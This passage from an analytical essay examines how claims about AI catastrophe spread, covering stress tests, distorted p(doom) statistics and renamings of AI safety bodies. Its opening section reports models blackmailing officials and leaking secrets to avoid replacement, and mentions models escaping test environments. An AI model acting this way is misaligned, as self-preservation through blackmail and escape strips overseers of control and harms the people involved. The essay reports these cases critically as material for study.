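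Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* notes that the story attracted a lot of media attention. Anthropic then ran similar tests on 16 models from several developers. It gave them harmless business goals, then either threatened to replace them or had the company in the test change direction in a way that conflicted with those goals. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reports that models from every developer did things such as blackmailing officials or leaking secrets to competitors at least some of the time, often despite direct orders not to. In one version of the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 made the threat 96 percent of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 79 percent of the time.

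This typifying example has advantages over the paperclip maximizer. It has a victim, something like a villain, and a plot familiar from television. It also illustrates a step in Bostrom's argument, because models with ordinary goals acted to prevent their own replacement. And it suggests practical remedies, such as testing models before release and limiting what they can do without approval.

However, the testers had designed the situation to leave the models with few other options. Fortune called it a "highly engineered experiment" and quoted the caveat that real workplaces usually offer "much more nuanced alternatives". The 96 percent figure is the rate of blackmail in that situation only. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, we would also need to know how often models end up in such situations. If it were once in a million tasks, blackmail would be very rare for any one user, but there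 would still be almost a thousand cases in every billion tasks.

Some critics suspected that the models were playing along with an obvious fiction. The researchers asked Claude to judge whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed 55 percent of the time when it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5 percent of the time when it concluded that it was a test, according to a summary in thezvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*. This counts against the idea that models misbehave only because they recognise a game. But Claude sorted the runs itself, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what drives its behaviour. The same summary explains that nobody had seen such blackmail outside tests because companies rarely let AI agents send emails or act without human approval. The absence of cases was therefore reassuring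 only as long as companies kept those limits.

The caveats are easy to leave out when retelling the story. In May 2026 The Jerusalem Post explained that the company was simulated, but it reported misconduct in "as many as 96% of tested scenarios". The 96 percent came from running one scenario many times, but a reader could easily think that Claude had behaved badly in 96 out of 100 different situations.

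A thought experiment can even be reported as a real event. In 2023 Tucker Hamilton, a US Air Force colonel, told a conference in London about a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone killed its operator for interfering with its mission. After newspapers around the world reported the story, Hamilton said that he had "misspoken" and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation. He had described a thought experiment, much like Bostrom's. Few editors would have put it on the front page if he had said so at the start.

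By the summer of 2026, claims-makers could cite real escapes from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic, and no longer had to rely on staged threats. Soon afterwards they could also cite the incident behind OpenAI's training pause. These incidents are better evidence that developers can fail to contain their models than the blackmail test is. They are weaker evidence about motives, since a model might leave a test environment because that is the quickest way to finish its task.

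## Where do the probability-of-doom figures come from, and what happens to them in public?

Numbers can change in the retelling as much as stories do. In the mid-1990s Joel Best read a doctoral student's research proposal that began, "Every year since 1950, the number of American children gunned down has doubled." Best assumed the student had miscopied the sentence, but found it word for word in the journal article the student had cited.

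The claim is impossible. Even if guns had killed only one child in 1950, annual doubling would have brought the number to more than a billion in 1980 and about 35 trillion in 1995, some 300 times as many people as have ever lived. Best traced the figure to the Children's Defense Fund, an American charity, which had written in 1994 that the number of children who died by gunfire each year had doubled since 1950. The article's author reworded that sentence and turned one doubling in more than forty years into a doubling every year.

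In *Damned Lies and Statistics* (2001), Best uses the term "mutant statistic" for a figure whose meaning changes as people repeat it. People can change a figure without lying, by generalising from a sample to everyone, changing what the number measures, or garbling a figure they find complicated. The best-known statistic about AI catastrophe changed in all these ways within about a year.

### "Half of AI researchers"

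The statistic comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) by AI Impacts, a small research group. The group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2021 and got 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17 percent.

For one question, respondents had to assume that machines would someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for the worst outcome was 5 percent. The mean was 14 percent, because a minority gave very high numbers. Forty-eight percent of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 10 percent chance, and 25 percent gave it no chance.

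AI Impacts also asked smaller groups more specific questions. It asked 149 people how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5 percent. It asked another 162 about the same outcome resulting from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Their median answer was 10 percent, and the "half of AI researchers" are the 81 people in this group who answered 10 percent or more.

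The higher answer to the second question is odd, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all of them together. AI Impacts suggests that respondents may have found the more detailed story more convincing, as people did with Tversky and Kahneman's Californian flood. But different people answered the two questions, so the gap may also be due to chance. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* notes that the median was close to the divide between 5 and 10 percent, so a few different answers could have moved it.

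By early 2023 Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, was telling audiences that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of humans going extinct because they couldn't control AI. Sundin examined the claim in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*. Harris had generalized from 162 survey respondents to all AI researchers. He had also left out that the survey counted disempowerment, in which people survive but have no say in a world run by machines.

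Max Tegmark, writing in Time, also left out the inability to control AI and said that half of researchers gave AI at least a 10 percent chance of causing extinction. This was false even of the respondents, whose median answer to the broader question was 5 percent. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told New York Times readers that over 700 top academics had answered, but that was the total for the whole survey.

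BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers* quoted Harris correctly, but its headline gave no percentage, only the claim that half of researchers "believe AI could cause humans to go extinct". Read literally, the claim is an understatement, since three-quarters of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome some chance. But many readers will have taken it to mean that half of researchers expect extinction.

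Some campaigners have been more careful. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the 48 percent figure and keeps the words "respondents" and "extremely bad". It still calls the sample "738 attendees", although AI Impacts chose people who had written papers, and only 559 answered the question that produced the figure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, cites a later survey and keeps the condition that AI can outperform humans at every task.

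### The fact-check had a mistake of its own

Sundin argued that the slogan rested on a response rate of 4 percent, since 162 is about 4 percent of 4,271. But most of the others never saw the question. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the software sends each question to a random fraction of respondents so that the survey can cover more topics. In 2023, an average of 96 percent of the people who saw a question answered it. The response rate in 2022 was 17 percent, so Sundin's 4 percent was a new mutant statistic.

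The small group does make the result less precise. Even if the 162 were a random sample of AI researchers, the true share could easily be anywhere from 42 to 58 percent.

Reassuring statistics also change as people repeat them. In 2025 many news outlets repeated a finding from an MIT report that 95 percent of companies' AI pilot projects were failing. According to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Fortune said the research included 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, but the report describes 52 interviews and 153 survey responses. The successful 5 percent may have been two or three companies.

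A better objection to the AI Impacts survey is that the 83 percent who didn't respond may think differently. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored an invitation to a later round. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she said that such surveys probably attract junior people and those "keen to have their voices heard". Grace replies that the invitation doesn't mention risk, that respondents are paid, and that very few people drop out when they reach the questions on extinction. In 2023, respondents who had hardly ever thought about the social effects of superhuman machines gave a median of 5 percent, the same as everyone else. This is good evidence that the result didn't come from worried researchers volunteering in large numbers.

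The 2023 survey was much larger, with 2,778 respondents from about 20,000 invitations. It asked three versions of the extinction question, and the medians were again 5 or 10 percent. In October 2025 Grace was still preparing the results of a 2024 round for publication.

A writer can honestly take quite different numbers from the same survey. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that researchers estimate a 14.4 percent risk of extinction within 100 years. That figure is the mean answer to a question that also covered disempowerment, and the median was 5 percent.

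The answers also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. Before the event, their mean answer to a slightly altered version of the question was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among the researchers in 2023.

Another approach is to ask researchers an open-ended question about what worries them. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* did this and found more concern about misuse, misinformation and jobs than about extinction. The two kinds of survey don't contradict each other, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still spend more time worrying about misinformation.

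### What does it mean to say "10 percent"?

Many people in the field have their own figure, which they call their *p(doom)*, short for "probability of doom". It is a subjective probability, meaning it measures how strongly a person believes that something will happen. Nobody can calculate it from past records, as an insurer does for house fires, because there are no known cases of a civilisation building superintelligence. Someone who says 10 percent means they are about as confident of a catastrophe as they would be of drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten.

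Philosophers often explain such probabilities with bets. A person whose probability is 10 percent should think $10 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. Such a bet doesn't work for human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the money.

A subjective probability can still be good or bad. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which they forecast a 30 percent chance. But checking this takes many forecasts, and extinction can happen only once. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at 1 percent and another at 10 percent. The first is giving survival a 99 percent chance and the second 90 percent, so if humanity survives, that would barely favour one estimate over the other. Experts also have no record of successful predictions about general AI, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting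 and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out.

Geoffrey Hinton's figures show how hard it can be to tell what even one person thinks. In Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, Hinton gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI systems will "take over". dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports his estimate as 20 percent for catastrophic harm within 20 years. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) reports it as 10 to 20 percent for human extinction within three decades. These are three different events; machines could, for example, take over without killing everyone.

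*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), which draws on a list in Wikipedia, gives Hinton's figure as 50 percent. In 2024 Hinton said that he personally thought the risk was above 50 percent, but that he usually gave 10 to 20 percent to allow for colleagues who thought it was lower. Either number fairly reports his opinion, as long as the reader knows whether it takes his colleagues' views into account.

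Lists of p(doom) figures make this confusion worse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates from below 0.01 percent (Yann LeCun) to 99.9 percent (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), though it warns that definitions of doom vary. It gives 46 percent for Paul Christiano. That number comes from a 2023 post in which Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent and the chance that most humans would die within ten years of powerful AI at 20 percent. The 46 percent was his estimate of the chance that humanity would somehow have irreversibly messed up its future within those ten years, which includes much more than AI catastrophe.

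### The event, the date and the condition

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger backed Coxon and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Many people who give such figures don't specify both an event and a time span. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) kept the words "more than". Maxwell (2026) dropped them from the headline of *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, which turned a minimum that could mean 11 percent or 60 into an estimate of 10.

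Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, went much further. Coxon had mentioned the end of the decade but given no number. The headline attributed Hubinger's 10 percent to Coxon and changed the date from 2036 to 2030. The article itself attributed the claims correctly, but many people read only headlines.

Other researchers offered their own figures that week. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. The table lists them with Hubinger's and two that Axios mentioned.

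| Person | Figure | Event | Time span | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | more than 10% | extinction | ten years | none stated |
| Irving | about 50% | extinction | none stated | none stated |
| Williams (reportedly) | 70% | extinction | three years | no regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Hinton | 10–20% | extinction | none stated | none stated |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none stated | none stated |

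These figures can't be ranked directly because they cover different time spans. A longer span gives disaster more time to happen, so the same figure can imply very different levels of danger. If the risk were the same every year, a 10 percent chance over ten years would mean about 1 percent a year, while 10 percent over a century would mean about 0.1 percent. Williams's 70 percent over three years works out at about 33 percent a year. That total is seven times Hubinger's minimum, but the yearly risk is more than thirty times as high.

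Williams's 70 percent figure also assumes no regulation or slowdown. His overall estimate would depend on how likely he thinks those are and how much he expects them to help. If he gave regulation or a slowdown an even chance, and thought the risk would then be 10 percent, his overall estimate would be half of 70 plus half of 10, or 40 percent. In that case, a headline that reported 70 percent without the condition would nearly double his estimate.

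The word "catastrophic" causes a similar problem. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, 18 of 24 AI risks had a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030. But its examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and Hurricane Katrina exceeded the financial threshold.

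### Superforecasters and experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament to find out whether people who disagreed about such risks could persuade each other. It recruited 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events a year or so ahead. From June to October they made forecasts, read each other's reasons and revised their numbers, and the institute rewarded persuasive arguments.

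According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert saw a 20 percent chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 6 percent chance of human extinction by then. The median superforecaster put these chances at 9 percent and 1 percent. These figures cover every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, so quoting the 6 percent as a forecast about AI creates another mutant statistic. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 3 percent among the experts and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters.

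Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. The superforecasters have the better record, but on short-term questions about politics and economics. The tournament also included short-term questions about AI, and Forecasting Research Institute (2025) announced the first accuracy results in September 2025. One question was whether an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent, and it happened in July 2025. Both groups had badly underestimated the pace of AI, the superforecasters more so. This weakens the case for the superforecasters' lower figure, although people who underestimate how fast AI improves could still be right that it won't kill everyone.

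The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results from May and June 2026, which are among the most useful available because the survey asked for forecasts under different assumptions. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert sees a 2 percent chance that it will cause a catastrophe by 2100, again defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median forecast is 10 percent.

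Much of the disagreement about risk may therefore be about speed. Although the 10 percent resembles Hubinger's figure and the old slogan, it covers a much longer period and a disaster that as many as nine in ten people could survive.

Superforecasters gave higher probabilities than experts for smaller disasters, reversing the usual pattern. The median superforecaster gave a 70 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62 percent for the median expert. Superforecasters evidently don't give low probabilities to everything involving AI.

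### Is it better to give a number?

People who favor giving numbers point out that words are vague. In 1961 the American military chiefs told President Kennedy that a planned invasion of Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. The officer who chose the phrase later said he had meant odds of about three to one against, but Kennedy's advisers took it as encouragement. Two people who call AI catastrophe "a serious risk" may not notice that one means 1 percent and the other 50 percent. Once they give numbers, they can ask each other why they differ, and check in a year whether either has changed their mind.

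Grace gives two more reasons for asking researchers to guess. The surveys disproved the once-common claim that nobody working in AI worried about extinction. Governments also have to guess, because any decision to regulate a technology or leave it alone depends on some view of the danger. Grace still treats the results as rough estimates and says that experts' answers are often inconsistent.

The main argument against probability-of-doom figures is that they sound more scientific than they are. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Hinton told CNN that anyone who offers one is "really just making a wild guess". Apart from his own guess, he would say only that the probability of a takeover was very likely more than 1 percent and less than 99 percent.

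Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change the answers. In a 2023 study, seeing examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, lowered people's estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by a factor of nearly a million. Grace replies that researchers have seen an effect this large only once, and that people who have thought hard about AI tend to give similar or higher numbers, not tiny ones. Even so, the effect is a good reason to ignore small differences between estimates, such as 10 percent and 12 percent.

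Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and criticised their "speculative calculations". Analysts usually measure a risk by multiplying the size of the loss by its probability. When the loss is all of humanity, even a tiny probability gives a huge result, so the calculation can depend on a number that somebody made up. Bareis and his colleagues would rather study how companies and governments use AI now, since any future catastrophe would have to develop from those conditions. But they also judge which futures are plausible, and leaving out the number doesn't make that judgment more certain.

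The public also hears these numbers differently from researchers. Axios writes that inside an AI company a 10 percent p(doom) is shorthand for "enormous uncertainty", and compares it with Boeing's head of safety telling passengers that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Harris's slogan came with a similar comparison in 2023. Sundin objected that nobody had designed the aircraft yet, and that it was like asking the Wright brothers about the safety of a jumbo jet. The aircraft comparison is misleading about the evidence, because aircraft engineers base their figures on tests and crash records. But it is fair about the stakes, and passengers would not be reassured to learn that the engineers were guessing.

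Giving a range helps with false precision, but repeating the figures can create false agreement. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models the first of the AI Impacts extinction questions. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Among the researchers who had answered the same question in 2023, that range ran from 0 to 70 percent. The models' training data probably included the surveys, and 18 percent of their explanations referred to polls, experts, forecasters or the like. A chatbot asked for its p(doom) may therefore repeat the old human guesses without showing how widely they varied.

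## Why has the problem been renamed so often?

According to Joel Best, advocates establish a new social problem by presenting an awful example, a name and some statistics. People who warn of AI catastrophe have never settled on a name. They have used at least seven, and the British and American governments have added their own since 2025.

People infer from a problem's name what kind of problem it is, who is competent to handle it and what would fix it. Many nineteenth-century Americans called a man who drank too much a drunkard and left him to clergymen and magistrates, whereas their grandchildren called such a man an alcoholic and sent him to a doctor. The behavior was the same, but different people now had the authority to deal with it.

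People may have renamed the problem to win over a particular audience, or because the subject changed and the old name no longer fit. If the reason was tactical, the new name should cover much the same thing as the old one and appear when a new audience starts to matter. If the subject changed, the technology or the work should have changed before the name did.

### From "friendly AI" to "alignment"

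Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the term "friendly AI" and used it in the title of his 2001 book-length essay, *Creating Friendly AI*. His readers were futurists who mostly wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, as he did then. The name suited them because it described the machine they hoped for rather than the disaster they might cause. He capitalised "Friendly" to mark it as a technical term, but outsiders could easily think it meant "polite".

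Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" to an academic audience in a 2002 journal article. He defined it as a risk that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. The term grouped AI with nuclear war and asteroids, which respectable scientists already studied. But it draws attention away from lesser disasters, since even one that killed a billion people wouldn't count if the survivors recovered.

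In *Superintelligence* (2014), which he wrote for a wider public, Bostrom called the central difficulty the "control problem". He meant only how to keep a superintelligent machine from harming the people who build it. He treated keeping the builders themselves honest as a separate, familiar problem, so readers who learned the name had little reason to think of controlling companies.

The same year, Stuart Russell began writing about "value alignment". He wanted to persuade AI researchers, many of whom heard the warnings as an attack on their work. He argued that building machines whose aims match ours should be part of AI, and pointed out that civil engineers just call their work building bridges, not "building bridges that don't fall down". "Alignment" sounds like an adjustment, whereas "control" suggests an opponent. The name also makes it easy to overlook the questions of whose values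 to use and whether to build the machine at all.

### "AI safety" and "frontier AI"

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy was calling for "AI safety engineering" by 2011. The shorter name "AI safety" became common among machine-learning researchers after 2016, when Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and four others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their main example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because its goal didn't include keeping the vase intact. They wrote that researchers needn't "invoke these extreme scenarios" about superintelligence, and that doing so could make the discussion too speculative.

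"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" explained its choice of framing at the time, which is good evidence that the choice was deliberate. It need not have been meant to hide concern about extinction, because the paper proposed experiments that researchers could run on existing systems, and "safety" was a fair name for that work. But the framing made extinction one extreme case in a field that also covered accidents as minor as a robot breaking a vase. People who studied bias and other present harms mostly called their field "AI ethics".

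"Frontier AI" became common in the summer of 2023. That July, researchers from companies, universities and think tanks used it in a paper on regulation to mean highly capable models that might be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum the same month. The term suited legislators, who could promise to regulate a few giant developers and leave start-ups alone. It also suited the developers, because it presented them as leaders in the field. Harm from older and cheaper models no longer got much attention.

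With "frontier AI", the subject had changed as well as the name. The term refers to a handful of very expensive general-purpose models, which did not exist in 2014. It has since entered law in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Gavin Newsom signed in 2025.

### Britain replaces "safety" with "security"

The British government gave its testing body four names in less than two years. It announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, called it the Frontier AI Taskforce by September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November. The institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025.

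In November 2023 the government announced that the institute would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications. His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

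Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change". Its remit did change, since it no longer included bias, but his claim was close to the truth in practice. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start, and its best-known tests had been of dangerous capabilities.

The word "security" usually implies an enemy, and none of Kyle's examples involved a machine escaping human control. The institute still continued to work on that risk after the announcement. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, which tests the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers without permission, and in July it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million international research fund. The institute therefore kept the most speculative part of its old remit when its name changed, but lost the part about harms already happening.

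This looks like a tactical renaming. Kyle announced it three days after J. D. Vance told the Paris summit that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety, and as defence ministers were gathering in Munich for a security conference. No public document shows that Kyle was trying to please Washington, but it is hard to find a change in the technology that week that would explain the new name.

### America's institute gets two new names

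The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its original job was to help develop standards for safety, security and testing, ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and places where researchers could test models for emerging risks.

On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The centre would be industry's main government contact for testing. It would look for "demonstrable" risks such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and examine foreign AI systems for hidden vulnerabilities. It would also oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

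Some of the old work continued under the new name. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described weaknesses that the American centre and its British counterpart had found in their systems. The same month the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and judged them less capable and less secure than American ones. That report fitted the centre's new remit much better than its old one. The American change went deeper than the British one because Lutnick gave the centre a new job, resisting foreign regulation, that has little to do with whether a model is dangerous.

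"Security" was still a favoured term a year later. Donald Trump wrote in a June 2026 White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that advanced AI made the country stronger but raised "new national security considerations".

By November 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. It had no permanent head, and two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared that politicians would alter or mute the centre's findings, while others thought closer ties to the president might bring it more money.

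It had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Members of Congress were asking why in August, before the latest change of name, so that change can't be the cause. The budget and the missing reports are better evidence of how seriously the government takes the danger than the word "safety" is.

### "Doomer"

Opponents of the warnings have also supplied a name, "doomer". In the 2000s it meant someone who expected oil shortages to bring down industrial civilisation. By 2023 it commonly meant someone who feared AI catastrophe. TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism* describes it as mostly an insult and occasionally a self-description. Spencer Kaplan, an anthropologist who studies AI safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area, told TechTarget that he had never heard any of them call themselves doomers.

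Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, called the word "basically a group signifier". He said that people who use it place their target in one camp and show that they belong to the other, the effective accelerationists, or e/accs, who want to build AI as fast as possible.

"Doomer" describes a kind of person, whereas the other names describe a danger or a task. If the problem is somebody's gloomy temperament, there is no need for regulation. The word also lumps together Yudkowsky, who thinks disaster is nearly certain, and a researcher who puts the chance at 5 percent and continues to work as usual. The people it describes made the insult easier by calling their own estimates of the chance of disaster "p(doom)".

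### "Super Intelligence"

Bostrom was writing about "superintelligence" in the 1990s, and his 2014 book made the word famous. By 2025 people used it to mean both a threat and a product. Meta named a division Meta Superintelligence Labs that summer, and in October the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

On 22 September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes AI "sound fake and it is not fake". He wanted American documents, and if possible the world's, to call it "super intelligence". Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, notes that Trump dismissed warnings about AI in the same speech and promised to encourage the technology, "not rein it in". Trump also claimed that climate campaigners had switched from "global warming" to "climate change" because the planet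 was cooling. In fact it was warming, and scientists had used both terms for decades. The Republican pollster Frank Luntz, one of the best-known advocates of saying "climate change", recommended the term in a memo in the early 2000s because it sounded less frightening.

A week after the speech, Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which orders federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that the only consultation the document cites is a poll of Trump's followers on his social network, Truth Social. "Super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes. Walker reports that "superior intelligence" had won at least one earlier poll. Six technology executives also signed the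 document, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

The order defines super intelligence as whatever American law already calls artificial intelligence, which is roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people. This definition is broad enough to include spam filters. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a better one. That deadline passed on 28 November, and *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still gave the original definition on 6 December.

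Croxton (2026) points out in *'Super Intelligence'* that Trump took over an existing term of art, though it is unclear whether he knew this. His use of the term is awkward for campaigners, because someone who learned it from a federal website could think that Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence would ban chatbots.

Officials have applied the order unevenly. By 30 September, NIST had retitled a 2017 web page *Super intelligence*, but the page still links to an "AI Risk Management Framework". Giella found "AI" in half of the 12 Energy Department projects in an announcement about super intelligence. Officials have renamed past policies too. Trump's July 2025 order on exporting the "American AI Technology Stack" appears in the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* as "The American SI Stack".

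Trump and Xi Jinping have also agreed to use the new term, according to the White House, as reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The channel they agreed on is officially for "SI incidents", which the White House has not defined. In Bostrom's sense, no such incident could happen until somebody built a superintelligence, but under Trump's definition any misbehaving program might qualify. American officials evidently have present systems in mind, since *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes plans to share testing methods.

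### Tactics or a new subject?

Trump's renaming looks like the clearest case of tactics, because he changed the word and kept the legal definition. But in the order he justified the new name by a change in the technology, writing that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when they first spoke of artificial intelligence. That is true of the best systems, but not of everything the order covers. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate. Litt (2026), in *Why Trump’s Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*, objects that people's language about AI already puts "far too much emphasis on intelligence, and far too little on artifice".

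The best case that a new name reflects a real change in the technology comes from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that renamed its AI policy programme "Super Intelligence Policy" on 2 November. Hammond explains in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* that chatbots struggled with basic arithmetic when the programme began in 2023, whereas the best models now make major mathematical discoveries in an afternoon. Hammond uses the new name only for persistent, goal-directed agents that outdo human experts in several ways, and leaves spam filters under "artificial intelligence". The distinction is sensible and the advance is real, but the think tank adopted the president's two-word spelling five weeks after his order. It may have wanted a new name because AI had progressed, but it probably chose this one for political reasons.

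Neither explanation fully accounts for the earlier names, some of which lost their specific meaning because they became popular. "Alignment" originally meant making a machine's aims match human values. By January 2022 OpenAI was using it for training language models to follow instructions, so a company could make progress on alignment by making its chatbot more helpful. "AI safety" similarly came to cover rude chatbots as well as extinction. Around 2022 some of those most worried about extinction, including Yudkowsky, began to call their own concern "AI notkilleveryoneism", a joke name with the advantage that no company would want to adopt it.

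"Superintelligence" may also be losing its narrower meaning, and at least one politician is trying to preserve it. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said in December that Congress would use "SI" only for a model that was close to superintelligence or had reached it.

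## Who funded, housed and popularised the claim?

Besides a name for the danger, the people who warned of AI catastrophe needed someone to explain it to outsiders and someone to pay the researchers. In *Environmental Sociology*, the Canadian sociologist John Hannigan (2006) lists six conditions that he thinks an environmental problem must meet before the public and politicians take it up. Most of them also make sense for other kinds of problem.

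### Hannigan's six conditions

Hannigan says a problem first needs scientific authority, ideally a body of data from the natural sciences. It also needs popularisers who can turn research into a demand. Some, like the biologist Edward Wilson, are scientists themselves, while others, like the activist Jeremy Rifkin, know the science second-hand.

Media attention and drama come next. Canadian cities were pouring enough sewage into rivers and bays each day to fill 32 large oil tankers, but hardly any reporters covered it because it happened out of sight. Greenpeace had more success publicising logging on Vancouver Island, because it showed photographs of the bare hillsides and called the area the "Brazil of the North".

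Hannigan's last two conditions are a visible economic incentive to act and an institutional sponsor. The incentive could be the undiscovered medicines that a rainforest might contain. The sponsor, such as a United Nations agency, makes the problem respectable and sustains attention to it.

The table applies these conditions to AI catastrophe. The marks are judgments, and another reader could reasonably move several of them up or down a step.

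| Condition | 2014 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific authority | Unmet: an argument that a few scientists supported | Partly met: Hinton and Bengio, but other leading researchers disagreed | Partly met: experiments and real incidents, but no agreement on what they imply |
| Popularisers | Partly met: a difficult book with famous readers | Met: founders of the field spoke to the public | Met: a bestseller and company insiders |
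| Media attention | Partly met: interest soon faded | Met | Met |
| Symbols or images | Partly met: paperclips and film robots | Partly met: a comparison with nuclear war | Partly met: blackmail tests and escapes, but no defining picture |
| Economic incentives | Unmet | Unmet | Partly met: businesses want AI agents they can control |
| Institutional sponsors | Partly met: small institutes | Partly met: a large funder, but brand-new government bodies | Met, though less securely in the United States |

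The economic condition, a financial incentive to act on the claim, has been the hardest to meet. Protecting a rainforest might yield a valuable drug, but nobody can sell human survival, and slowing AI down would cost investors a great deal of money.

### Two books for different readers

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a difficult book. It covers how people might build a superintelligent machine, how they might control it, and how each method of control could fail. Many people learned the argument from famous readers such as Elon Musk without reading the book themselves. Its most important readers may have been philanthropists.

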